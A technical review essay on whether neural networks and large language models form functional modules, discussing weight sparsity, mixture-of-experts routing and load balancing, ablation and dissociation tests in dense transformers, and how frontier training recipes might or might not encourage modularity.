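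In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied weights without choosing a task in advance. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for where the weight matters, and they tested the rule on new text. A rule passed if it accounted for at least three-quarters of the weight's effect and applied to no more than half of the text. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights had rules that reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training therefore gives a larger share of weights a narrow role, but most non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no short rule that passed.

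Sparsity probably has these effects only if it shapes training. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that pruning vision transformers made their weights more modular but did not simplify their computation. With 70% of the weights removed, the circuits for recognising a class of object were slightly larger than in the dense model, at about 21% of the nodes instead of 20%. This is further evidence that modular weights don't imply modular functions.

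Some direct evidence suggests that sparse weights separate tasks, but it comes only from small networks. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, used an L1 penalty and found sets of weights that preserved one rule better than others after all the other weights were deleted. They found such sets in a tiny transformer as well. For language models, the evidence so far supports the claim that sparse weights give smaller circuits with more specialised parts, but not that they give separate modules for different tasks.

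### Sparse activity and the Dragon Hatchling

A model can also have dense weights and sparse activity. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer be active at a time. To measure how understandable the neurons were, they had another language model describe each neuron and then predict from the description whether the neuron would be active in new examples. The predictions were 87% correct, where guessing would give 50%. They were 61% correct for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 67% correct for a dense model of the same width.

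They also looked for the neurons behind 15 individual predictions. For 14 of them, a circuit of at most 50 neurons was enough, and the median was 12. But a circuit for one prediction shows even less about separation than a circuit for a whole task, because another prediction of the same kind may use different neurons.

In *The Dragon Hatchling*, Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim about modularity. Their language model, which they compare to a brain, consists of neurons that interact locally, and its activity is sparse and never negative. They report that it performs about as well as transformers with the GPT-2 architecture at sizes from 10 million to one billion parameters. They also report that the network of interactions between its neurons is highly modular and that a few neurons have far more connections than the rest.

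In Dorrell and colleagues' theory, too, activity can't be negative, and this can lead to separate neurons for different variables if activity is penalised. But Kosowski and colleagues' claim is about the graph of interactions, and their evidence comes from products of the model's weight matrices. Béna and Goodman showed, using two groups of neurons, that a graph can score high on modularity while its parts barely specialise. Kosowski and colleagues also report connections that strengthen when the model processes a particular concept. This suggests that single connections can be specialised, but only removing groups of neurons would show whether the groups are specialised too.

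### How a router chooses experts

In an ordinary transformer, each layer has one feed-forward network that processes every token. A mixture of experts replaces it with many smaller networks, the experts. The router calculates a score for each expert from the token's current activity x and turns the scores into probabilities p₁, …, pₙ that add up to 1. Only the k experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the layer outputs

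Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and the sum runs over the k chosen experts. Some models add shared experts, which process every token.

Without a further incentive, the router may send most tokens to a few experts, and the others then receive too little training to become useful. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) describes this as routing collapse. Developers usually prevent it with a load-balancing loss:

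L = n Σ fᵢ Pᵢ.

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives and Pᵢ is its average probability over all tokens. The sum runs over the n experts. Training minimises the prediction loss plus α times this loss. Since fᵢ is computed by counting tokens, gradient descent can lower this loss only through the probabilities, and it most strongly reduces those of the experts that receive the most tokens.

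### When balancing works against specialisation

Suppose there are four experts, each token uses one of them, and the training batch contains only code. If the router divides the code equally between experts 1 and 2, f and P are both ½ for these two and 0 for the others, so the loss is 4 × (¼ + ¼) = 2. If it divides the code equally between all four experts, the loss is 1, so balancing pushes the router to use every expert for code.

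Now suppose the batch also contains an equal amount of prose, which goes to experts 3 and 4. Each expert receives a quarter of the tokens, and the loss is 1 even though the experts are fully specialised. Whether balancing opposes specialisation therefore depends on the variety of text used to calculate the loss.

*Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) describes how developers have changed their methods accordingly. Early models such as OpenMoE calculated the loss over small batches, whose tokens often came from a single subject. Qwen3 calculates it over a much larger batch. DeepSeek-V3 instead adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score, which steers tokens away from busy experts without adding a balancing term to the gradients.

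*Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) measured the effect of balancing on specialisation. The measure was the mutual information between the subject of a text, d, and the chosen expert, e:

Σ p(d, e) log [p(d, e) / (p(d) p(e))].

The sum runs over all pairs of subject and expert, and it is 0 if every subject uses the experts in the same proportions. With seven equally common subjects, it reaches its maximum of about 1.95 if the chosen expert always identifies the subject. Raising α made the load more even but reduced the mutual information at every step. Methods that adjusted biases produced both a more even load and higher mutual information.

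The survey *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026) explains that DeepSeekMoE uses shared experts for common skills such as general syntax, so that the routed experts can learn rarer skills and knowledge of particular subjects. Without shared experts, every routed expert may have to learn some of the common skills.

Large models spread their experts over many machines, and sending each token to many of them takes time. Limiting each token to experts on a few machines reduces that time, and should also lead training to favour experts that work well with others on the same machine. This could produce groups of cooperating experts, but the groups wouldn't have to correspond to subjects or skills.

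### What do experts specialise in?

According to the same survey, the OLMoE paper found strong specialisation, with some experts concentrating on particular abilities or parts of the training data. Other studies found that routing depended mostly on the token itself or on simple categories such as prepositions and punctuation. These two kinds of specialisation can be hard to tell apart, because an expert for brackets will look like an expert for code if code contains most of the brackets.

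*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that some experts had an unusually large share of the neurons specific to one subject. These experts also received more of that subject's tokens than of other subjects' tokens. The difference largely persisted for types of token that occur in every subject, so word choice can't fully explain it. But experts still contained neurons for several subjects, so the boundaries between experts don't match those between functions.

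In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that in each of three models, the same small group of experts received most of the routing weight for every subject, even if the model already had shared experts. This "standing committee" seemed to deal with syntax and the structure of reasoning, while less-used experts supplied knowledge of particular subjects. Most of the computation is therefore common to all subjects, although some specialisation may exist outside the committee.

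Routing patterns alone are also weak evidence of what experts do. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that these patterns reflect the geometry of the model's activity and not necessarily expertise in a subject. A simple router scores an expert highly if the token's activity points in a direction assigned to that expert. Tokens with similar activity therefore go to the same experts, and would do so even if the directions were random. Two texts about chemistry could use the same experts even if those experts were no better at chemistry than the others. To test whether they are better, researchers have to remove experts and measure what the model can still do.

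### Training experts to work without the rest

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, removed experts from an ordinary model and from one they had trained to be modular. Both models had 14 billion parameters, about one billion of them active for each token, and were trained on one trillion tokens. Each layer had 127 routed experts and one shared expert, and each token used eight experts.

In the modular model, EMO, the router selected one pool of experts for each document. It averaged its probabilities over all the tokens in the document and selected the experts with the highest averages. Each token could then use only experts from that pool. Because the text within a document usually concerns one subject, the researchers used document boundaries instead of subject labels. They also varied the pool size at random during training so that the model would work with different numbers of experts.

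This constraint makes a group of experts sufficient for a document, but it doesn't make different documents use different groups. Load balancing can do this, but balancing over a small batch pushes each document to use all the experts. That conflicted with the constraint and made training unstable. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore balanced the load over a larger and more varied set of documents, where the load is even only if different documents use different experts.

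They then kept only the experts most relevant to a subject, such as physics or history, and tested the reduced model on questions about that subject.

| Measure | Ordinary mixture | EMO |
|---|---:|---:|
| MMLU, questions on many subjects | 42.4% | 42.8% |
| Average on five text-generation tests | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 13.9% | 12.0% |
| Drop when keeping 25% of the experts | about 10 points | about 1 point |
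| Drop when keeping 12.5% of the experts | about 15 points | about 3 points |

The first three rows are for the full models. EMO scored slightly lower on four of the five groups of tests, so the modularity may have slightly reduced performance. The difference between the reduced models is much larger. Guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so a drop of 10 points would erase more than half of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing.

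Not every objective that encourages specialisation has this effect. An earlier model, ModuleFormer, was trained to maximise the mutual information between tokens and experts. When Wang, Bhagia and Min tried to reproduce it, their version did no better than an ordinary mixture of experts and got considerably worse with fewer than 40% of its experts. A close match between tokens and experts doesn't guarantee that a small group of experts can handle a whole subject. Other developers have trained experts separately on predefined subjects and then merged them, but this fixes the division between experts in advance.

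The EMO result shows that a small group of experts is sufficient for a subject, but not that different subjects need different groups, since one group could be enough for all of them. Wang, Bhagia and Min's analysis of routing makes a single shared group unlikely. Groups of experts in EMO specialised in subjects such as mathematics or code, whereas those in the ordinary model specialised in features such as prepositions and punctuation. A double dissociation, for example between mathematics and history, would be more conclusive.

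Even with such a result, only part of the model would be modular, because all subjects use the same attention layers and shared expert. Ordinary expert routing divides the computation between sub-networks but doesn't make them independent. EMO comes closer to functional modules because its training required groups of experts to work without the others.

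## Are dense pretrained transformers modular?

Developers build separate sub-networks into a mixture-of-experts model before training. A dense transformer uses all its weights for every token, so any modules in it have to come from training. Its wiring has no obvious divisions, because every feed-forward neuron can read from and write to the whole residual stream. Researchers therefore look for functional modules by working out which neurons matter for which tasks, then disabling those neurons to see what the model can no longer do.

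### Sorting neurons into experts after training

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, made one of the first direct searches of this kind. They scored the feed-forward neurons of T5, a dense language model, on 576 narrow abilities. Of these, 529 were semantic (each telling apart two senses of a word), 39 were factual (each telling true statements about one type of relation from false ones), and eight were tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive.

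Zhang and colleagues treated each ability as a yes-or-no question about a text. They measured how well each neuron's highest activity in each text separated the "yes" texts from the "no" texts, and counted the top 1% of neurons in each layer as specialised for that ability.

In the trained model, two abilities of the same kind shared more specialised neurons than two of different kinds. In an untrained model, any two abilities shared about 1% of their specialised neurons, as expected by chance. In the trained model, however, different kinds of ability also overlapped. Knowledge and tasks, for example, shared far more neurons than chance would predict.

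Zhang and colleagues looked for modules by dividing the neurons in each feed-forward layer into 16 equal groups, or experts, using an existing method based on correlations between neurons. This did not change the model's weights, and the model still used all its neurons for every token. They counted an expert as functional if it contained significantly more specialised neurons than it would if those neurons were distributed at random.

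| Kind of ability | Functional experts in random groups | Functional experts in correlated groups |
|---|---:|---:|
| Semantic | 25.2% | 33.8% |
| Knowledge | 6.1% | 21.4% |
| Tasks | 0.7% | 12.0% |

The regrouping can't create specialisation, since it doesn't change the model. But it always returns 16 equal groups, whether or not the model has 16 modules, and the significance test is too easy to pass. Only about 0.1% of random groups should count as functional, yet a quarter of them did for semantic abilities, because the test treats the abilities as independent but the same neurons are often specialised for many of them. A neuron specialised for 100 pairs of word senses adds 100 to the count of whichever group it lands in.

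The comparison with random groups is therefore more informative than the test itself. It gives weak evidence of modules for word senses and stronger evidence for knowledge and tasks, although there were only eight tasks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the real modules could differ in size or contain smaller modules. Their method seems to detect a tendency for related neurons to group together, but it also partly determines the borders between the groups.

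They then divided each layer more finely, into 96 experts, and added noise to the experts that best predicted the answers to four tasks. Disturbing 10% of the experts in the last four layers, about 3% of those in the model, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30%, to chance level. Accuracy also fell on five tasks that had not been used to choose the experts. When more than 6% of neurons were disturbed, disturbing whole experts did more harm than disturbing the same number of individually chosen neurons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that neurons in an expert work together.

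This shows that the experts were necessary, but not that they were separate. The researchers chose experts that were useful for several tasks and measured the damage on tasks of the same general kind, so a model that had lost all ability to process language would have given the same result.

Zhang and colleagues also trained T5 from scratch to see when the groups form. At each saved checkpoint, they ranked the experts by how well they predicted each ability. After about 15% of training, the rankings at successive checkpoints had a correlation of 0.9. The rankings of individual neurons took about 75% of training to become that stable. Averaging over many neurons makes rankings steadier, but it can't fully explain this difference, because random groups of neurons settled later than the experts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training first establishes a coarse division of labour and then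 fills in the details. However, they took the groups from the finished model, so they could not have detected a different grouping early in training.

### Borrowing a test from neuroscience

Neuroscientists locate the language areas in a person's brain by comparing its activity during sentences with its activity during lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this test to 18 language models, using 240 sentences and 240 lists. They treated each coordinate of the residual stream after each layer as a unit, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per layer has 131,072 units. They classified units as language-selective if their activity rose the most for sentences compared with the lists.

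They silenced up to 1% of the units in ten of the models. Intact models continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Four of five example models still did so when random units were silenced, and the fifth wrote "jumped over the lazy lamb". All five produced gibberish when the language-selective units were silenced. Silencing just 0.125% of the units greatly reduced performance on three language benchmarks if the units were language-selective, but hardly reduced it if they were random.

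People with damage confined to their language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about what others believe. AlKhamissi and colleagues say this dissociation is not evident in language models. A model without its language-selective units can't understand the question, so it fails every task posed in words. Comparing the effect of removing these units with that of removing random ones shows that they are important, but not that they are important only for language.

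The same limitation applies to *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), which looked for neurons that represent parts of speech in Llama-3. Disabling the key neurons for verbs caused a distortion of 46.3%, compared with 4.5% for random neurons. Showing that these neurons are specific to verbs would also require checking that disabling them leaves nouns intact.

AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for units that deal with other people's beliefs by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Silencing the selected units had the expected effect on mathematics in only three of ten models, and on questions about beliefs in only four.

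Nobody has established why the models differ. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that these systems may emerge in fewer models or be harder to find. They tested no model with more than 13 billion parameters and used one benchmark for each ability. The selection of units may also have been too noisy, because it used only ten stories of each kind. If none of the 131,072 units in a model distinguished the two kinds of story, about 1,300 would still pass a statistical test at the 1% level by chance. The method selects the top 1% of units, so it would select about that many whether or not any of them distinguished the stories.

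### A test in both directions

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) come closer to a double dissociation in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six dense models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, released in 2024 and early 2025, on 46 tasks. Eight tasks tested language (mostly grammar), 20 tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine tested physical reasoning and nine tested social reasoning.

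Every problem came in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers gave each feed-forward neuron the score

(activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient,

where the gradient measures how much the model's preference for the right answer changes with the neuron's activity. A neuron scores high only if it distinguishes the two versions and also influences the answer. Han and colleagues added up the scores over all the problems in a task and selected the top 0.1% of neurons.

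The neurons selected for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% on average when the tasks were in the same domain and by 3.0% when they were in different domains. The overlap is the number of neurons selected for both tasks divided by the number selected for at least one. If the same number of neurons is selected for each task, two tasks share about 23% of their selected neurons within a domain and 6% across domains. Two random selections of that size would share 0.1%. Tasks in different domains therefore share about 60 times as many selected neurons as expected by chance, but most of the neurons selected for two tasks in the same domain are still different.

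To test whether the neurons matter, Han and colleagues disrupted those selected for one task during another. They replaced each neuron's activity with what it would have been on the alternative version of the problem. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Domain | Own neurons disrupted, other tasks in the domain | Own neurons disrupted, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons disrupted, tasks in this domain |
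|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The separation is clear for language and formal reasoning and weaker for physical reasoning, while the differences for social reasoning were not statistically significant. These averages give scores of only about 0.17 for language against formal reasoning and 0.04 for physical against social reasoning on Saha and colleagues' dissociation index. But high scores were unlikely because the disruptions were small and used neurons selected for a different task.

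The tasks within a domain have similar wording, which might explain why they share neurons. Seven of the nine physical tasks, for example, use the same template. Han and colleagues found that grouping tasks by their neurons matched the four domains much better than grouping them by prompt similarity. When they controlled for the best measure of prompt similarity, the effect of domain was smaller but still significant. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks, and found that only the language tasks separated from the rest. This makes it less likely that the prompts alone produced the four groups.

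### How much of the separation depends on the method?

Han and colleagues disrupt a neuron by replacing its activity on one version of a sum with its activity on another, which could make domains look more separate than they are. Both versions have the same grammar, so a neuron that deals with grammar has much the same activity in both. Replacing one value with the other then does no harm, even if the model needs that neuron to read the sum.

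In one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, they also set the neurons to zero. Zeroing language neurons reduced accuracy by 8.5 points on other language tasks and 0.7 on tasks from other domains. For formal reasoning, the figures were 6.2 and 0.7, and for social reasoning, 1.5 and 0.6. Accuracy still fell more within each domain than outside it, but the losses within each domain were much smaller than with the first method. The model can evidently do most of these tasks without the neurons that scored highest.

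Han and colleagues' language neurons also play a narrower role than their name suggests. The score measures a neuron's activity only at the last token before the answer, so it misses neurons that matter only while the model reads the question. The neurons it finds help to choose between words such as "is" and "are", whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues' language-selective units respond to sentences in general. This may be why disrupting the language neurons left reasoning intact, while silencing the language-selective units destroyed every ability tested.

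The result also depends on how many neurons the experimenter selects. The next table converts Han and colleagues' overlap scores into the share of neurons two tasks have in common, averaged over the six models. The accuracy losses are for Qwen2.5-32B, using the original disruption method.

| Neurons selected per task | Shared, same domain | Shared, different domains | Loss in points, same domain | Loss in points, different domains |
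|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05% | 23% | 5% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 23% | 6% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 18% | 9% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 25% | 19% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Larger selections overlap more by chance, but chance accounts for only 5% in the last row. The neurons that matter most for a task are therefore fairly specific to its domain, while somewhat less important ones are increasingly shared by all domains. A disruption strong enough to cause severe losses in one domain also causes substantial losses in the others.

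### A workspace that many computations share

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied what different computations in a model have in common. They drew on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised processors working in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace they can all read. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may not be dense, since Anthropic has not published the model's architecture.

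For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream, h, would change the residual stream at the last layer, for the same token and later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h.

The matrix W turns the last layer's activity into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and each row of WJ is a direction for one token. Moving the activity along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later. Only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of combinations of so few directions the J-space, and it accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activity.

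Many computations use these directions, even when the words don't appear in the model's output. When answering how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model represents "spider" as an intermediate step. Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. In Sonnet 4.5, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time over 50 questions of this type. A single swap can also redirect several operations. Replacing "France" with "China" made the model output China's capital, language and continent. But the standard swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials across 16 operations and several kinds of concept.

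Other computations did not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model seems to represent the language in at least two ways, one for answering questions about it and another for writing in it. General damage can't explain this result, because the swap produced a specifically French answer rather than an arbitrary wrong one.

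Suppressing the most active J-space directions impaired the model's more complex internal reasoning, but it could still speak fluently and parse its input. This is a single dissociation, so the impairment could partly reflect the difficulty of the reasoning tasks.

The experiments provide some evidence of a division between flexible and automatic processing, but they don't show separate modules for subjects such as mathematics or social reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues say that, unlike the brain in the theory, the model has "no obviously separable input processors". A shared workspace is equally compatible with modules that exchange information through a narrow channel, which is roughly what Simon meant by near-decomposability, and with one large network that reads and writes the same few directions. Either way, skills that rely on the workspace can't be fully independent, because damage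 to it would affect all of them.

### What would settle the question?

This evidence could mean that dense transformers are partly specialised, or that their functions overlap so much that nobody can understand one part without the rest. Han and colleagues' interventions, which showed the same pattern in six models from four families, support the first reading. The workspace and the neurons that different domains share support the second. The two readings are hard to separate at present because they draw on different parts of the neuron ranking. Specialisation is clearest in the top 0.1% of neurons, but disrupting so few leaves most of the ability in place.

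A full double dissociation test would be decisive. An experimenter would silence more and more of the neurons selected for formal reasoning until the model could only guess on new formal problems, then measure how much of its social reasoning was left. The experimenter would then repeat the test in reverse, starting with the neurons for social reasoning. Silencing random groups of neurons until the total damage was the same would show how much of the loss is general. The partial specialisation amounts to real modules if each ability can disappear while the other stays nearly intact, but the abilities overlap too much to count as modules if both always fail together.

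The experimenter should repeat the test with directions in the joint activity of many neurons, and could start with the directions for syntax and meaning that Saha and colleagues found but did not remove.

To show that someone could understand a part by itself, the experimenter would also have to keep only that part working and hold the rest of the model at its average activity. Groups of experts in EMO passed a similar test, but their training had required them to work without the other experts. No comparable result exists for a whole domain of reasoning in a dense transformer.

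## Does frontier training supply any of these pressures?

Checking whether large language models train under any of the conditions that made small networks modular requires published training recipes, but many recipes are secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and training data and computing power were among the least disclosed topics. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in a middle group that averaged 36.

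The evidence therefore comes mostly from developers who release their models' weights and describe the training in technical reports. The leading closed laboratories may train their models differently.

### Do the goals change?

Pretraining, which uses most of the computation, has a nearly constant goal. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters that learned to predict the next token on 33 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and other text. The batches grew to 94.4 million tokens, or about 5,900 sequences of 16,000 tokens each. If a fifth of all sequences were code, the share of code in a batch this size would typically differ from 20% by about half a percentage point. Training took at least 350,000 steps, with one batch per step.

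A constant mixture of tasks can still have part of the effect that alternating goals had in evolution. In Kashtan and colleagues' linear model, alternation worked because it made the average over all goals matter, and a mixed batch averages over its tasks directly. The tasks also share subgoals, as when a physics question in French and a program with French comments both require French. But a nonlinear network can get every task right at once without separating the functions. When Qian and colleagues trained their networks on all four independent functions together, the functions stayed mixed without suitable noise.

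Pretraining also doesn't require a model to readapt when its task changes. The evolved logic circuits had no input that indicated the current goal, so their wiring had to change every time the goal did. A language model can usually infer the task from its prompt, and can switch from French to physics without changing any weights.

The data do change between stages of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually complete account of these stages for a 375-billion-parameter model. Pretraining had two phases with different data. Mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on more carefully chosen text, had four stages. Reinforcement learning came next, followed by fine-tuning on demonstrations.

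That makes eight stages and seven changes. The later stages plausibly recombine earlier skills, since an agent that repairs software has to read instructions, write code and use tools. But Kashtan and Alon's circuits typically went through about 70 goal switches before the first perfect solution, alternating between the same two goals.

In the linear model, each goal can also last only so long, because the penalty on squared entries slowly pulls the matrix back to a mixed solution. The nearest counterpart in DeepSeek-V4-Pro is weight decay, which shrinks each weight by 0.002% per step at the highest learning rate. At that rate, a weight that nothing else affected would lose 63% of its size in 50,000 steps. The analogy is loose, but it suggests that hundreds of thousands of steps on one mixture would be enough to erase structure that depended on switching.

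The closest match to alternating goals is the training of the smallest K2-Horizon model, which has 0.9 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone had made its outputs lose their variety, so the developers trained it on mathematics, then code, then mathematics, then code again. The goal switched only three times, and the K2-Horizon report doesn't test whether the two skills became more separate. Others could test this, because the developers released checkpoints from every training stage.

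For two slightly larger models, the coding version worked better when it started from a model already trained on mathematics. This suggests that the two skills help each other, which would favour sharing weights over separating them.

For the largest models, developers increasingly train specialists side by side instead of in sequence. *DeepSeek-V4* reports more than ten, for subjects such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. A single student model then learns from all of them by on-policy distillation, which means that the student writes its own answers and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the specialists. The loss is

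Σ wᵢ D(student ‖ specialist i),

where D measures how far apart two sets of token probabilities are and wᵢ is the importance of each specialist. It depends only on outputs, so a student that mixes all its skills can do as well as one that keeps them apart.

*K2-Horizon* instead combines the weights of five specialists directly, which takes a few minutes and preserves most of what each had gained. The specialists' weight changes evidently interfere little, but they could still be in the same parts of the network, because two random directions in a space of 375 billion dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular even if both involve every weight.

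### Do connections cost anything?

The pretraining losses listed in *DeepSeek-V4* reward predicting tokens and balancing the load on experts. None penalises the number or length of connections. The remaining candidate is weight decay, which is nearly universal. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, lists a setting of 0.1 for GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, three large open-weight models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) also treats 0.1 as the default.

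At each step, training changes a weight matrix W to

(1 − ηλ)W − ηO,

where η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay and O the update calculated from the gradient. Apte explains that with the optimisers now in use, this is not the same as adding an L2 penalty to the loss, and that its main benefits are stability and a lower final loss. It has no more tendency to separate functions than L2, however. Multiplying all weights by the same factor shrinks a rotated layer exactly as much as one with separate neurons.

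The way developers calculate O has also changed. Most previously used AdamW, which rescales each weight's update separately, so the path of training depends on which directions coincide with neurons. According to Apte, open frontier mixtures of experts released since 2025 with published recipes use Muon for most weights. The accumulated gradient can be written as PΣQᵀ, where P and Q contain perpendicular directions and Σ contains their strengths. Muon replaces it with PQᵀ, so every direction counts equally. If R rotates a layer's neurons, the gradient becomes RPΣQᵀ and the update becomes RPQᵀ, which is the old update rotated by R.

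In a linear network, then, Muon isn't biased toward separate neurons, though activation functions could still create such a bias. Nobody appears to have tested whether the switch from AdamW to Muon made language models more or less modular.

Training does force sparse activity in mixtures of experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sends each token to 6 of 384 routed experts per layer, plus one shared expert. The 36-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model applies the idea to attention, using 4 of 64 "value experts" for each token, so attention is no longer the same for every subject. But sparse routing doesn't guarantee functional modules. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro's first three layers, a fixed formula assigns experts by token identity, whatever the text is about. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) also found that the usual balancing loss can disrupt the match between the router and individual experts.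 DeepSeek-V4-Pro, however, applies only a very small balancing loss.

### Does communication between chips act as a wiring cost?

A transformer's weights have no length, but they are stored on chips in different positions. In a mixture-of-experts model, these chips have to send each token's activations to the chosen experts and return the results.

*DeepSeek-V4* calculates when this delays training. If the layer has width h and each expert has width d, processing one token in one expert takes 6hd arithmetic operations and moves 3h bytes. The software processes some tokens while others are in transit, so communication adds no delay as long as

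chip speed / bandwidth ≤ 6hd / 3h = 2d.

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, d is 3,072, so the limit is 6,144 operations per byte. Experts half as wide would halve the limit, so the same chips would need up to twice the bandwidth. Slow links are therefore a reason to choose wider experts.

*LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes another response to communication overhead, a shortcut connection around the experts that lets more communication happen during computation. The need to communicate thus shapes the architecture, as the need to limit wiring may have shaped the layout of brains.

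The amount of communication doesn't normally affect the loss, though. The 3h bytes depend on the layer's width, not its weights. Setting a weight to zero therefore saves no communication, so gradient descent gets no signal to remove it.

Limiting each token to experts on a few machines could still favour groups of experts that work well together. DeepSeek-V3 had such a limit, but *DeepSeek-V4* removes it and redesigns how the work is divided between machines to keep training efficient. In this series of models, better engineering has therefore weakened the resemblance to a wiring cost.

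Developers can add a penalty for communication to the loss. *TA-MoE* (2023) added a routing loss with penalties that depend on the connections between machines, so that experts near a token in the computer system became more likely to process it. If a developer distributes documents over the machines at random, this loss would sort tokens by machine and not by subject. The loss also applies only to the choice of expert, so it does not penalize connections inside the experts.

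Developers select among architectures partly by communication cost, a process more like evolution than gradient descent. But they compare a limited number of designs, whereas in Clune and colleagues' experiments a connection cost influenced selection over 25,000 generations.

### Is there noise of the right kind?

Dropout produced separate groups in Qian and colleagues' task, but developers have been removing it from large-scale pretraining. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that models that train on each text only once predict text better without dropout and score higher on tests of grammar and question answering. With enough training, models without dropout were also easier to edit. The suggested reason is that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, which would fit the near-duplicate neurons that Lange and colleagues found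 in image classifiers.

Low-precision arithmetic may be a partial replacement. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how the chip-maker NVIDIA pretrained a model using four bits per number in many matrix multiplications. Apart from the sign, the format can represent only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Blocks of numbers share a scale factor that brings them into this range.

The gaps between these values grow with size. A number between 4 and 6 can be off by as much as 1, and a number between 2 and 3 by as much as 0.5. If numbers are spread evenly within each gap, the root-mean-square error for values from 1 to 6 is about 8 to 12% of the value. Qian and colleagues obtained four groups with multiplicative noise of a similar strength, 0.1.

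Rounding weights can have the same effect as rounding activity. If a weight w has a random relative error of size σ, the mean squared error in the signal it carries from a neuron with activity h is σ²w²h², the same as for multiplicative noise in the neuron. *DeepSeek-V4* reports rounding the weights of experts to four bits during post-training, so this form of noise isn't limited to NVIDIA's model.

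However, rounding differs from the noise in the small networks in two ways. The gap between adjacent values is constant from 0 to 2, so small numbers in a block with large ones get errors of a fixed size, like additive noise, which did not separate functions. Ordinary rounding also gives the same number the same error every time, so the network can learn to compensate for it.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* does use random rounding, but for gradients. It also applies random Hadamard transforms to the inputs used to calculate weight updates. These transforms mix coordinates, like the rotation in the earlier two-neuron example. They spread large values over many coordinates, so a rounding error is less closely tied to a particular neuron.

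The developers also try to make rounding matter as little as possible. NVIDIA's team took the model at three points in training, switched it to 16-bit numbers and trained it on another 74 billion tokens. On average, the four-bit model's loss was less than 0.4% higher. So reorganising the network to resist rounding may bring little further gain, although the network could already have adapted. Training Qian and colleagues' small network with four-bit rounding instead of noise would test directly whether rounding makes its functions separate.

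### Does activity cost anything?

In Dorrell and colleagues' theory, the pressure towards separate neurons comes from penalising activity that can't go below zero. Training reports contain a different kind of restriction on activity. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a z-loss of 10⁻⁴ log²Z, where Z is the sum used to turn the model's final scores into probabilities. This loss keeps those scores from growing too large but doesn't directly penalise the activity of hidden neurons.

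*DeepSeek-V4* reports clamping, which cuts off values beyond a limit of 10 in part of each expert. Clamping does not penalize activity below that limit.

Hidden activity is usually not restricted to positive values either. The K2-Horizon and DeepSeek-V4 models use the SwiGLU activation function. It calculates two weighted sums, g and u, for each neuron and outputs

u × g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ).

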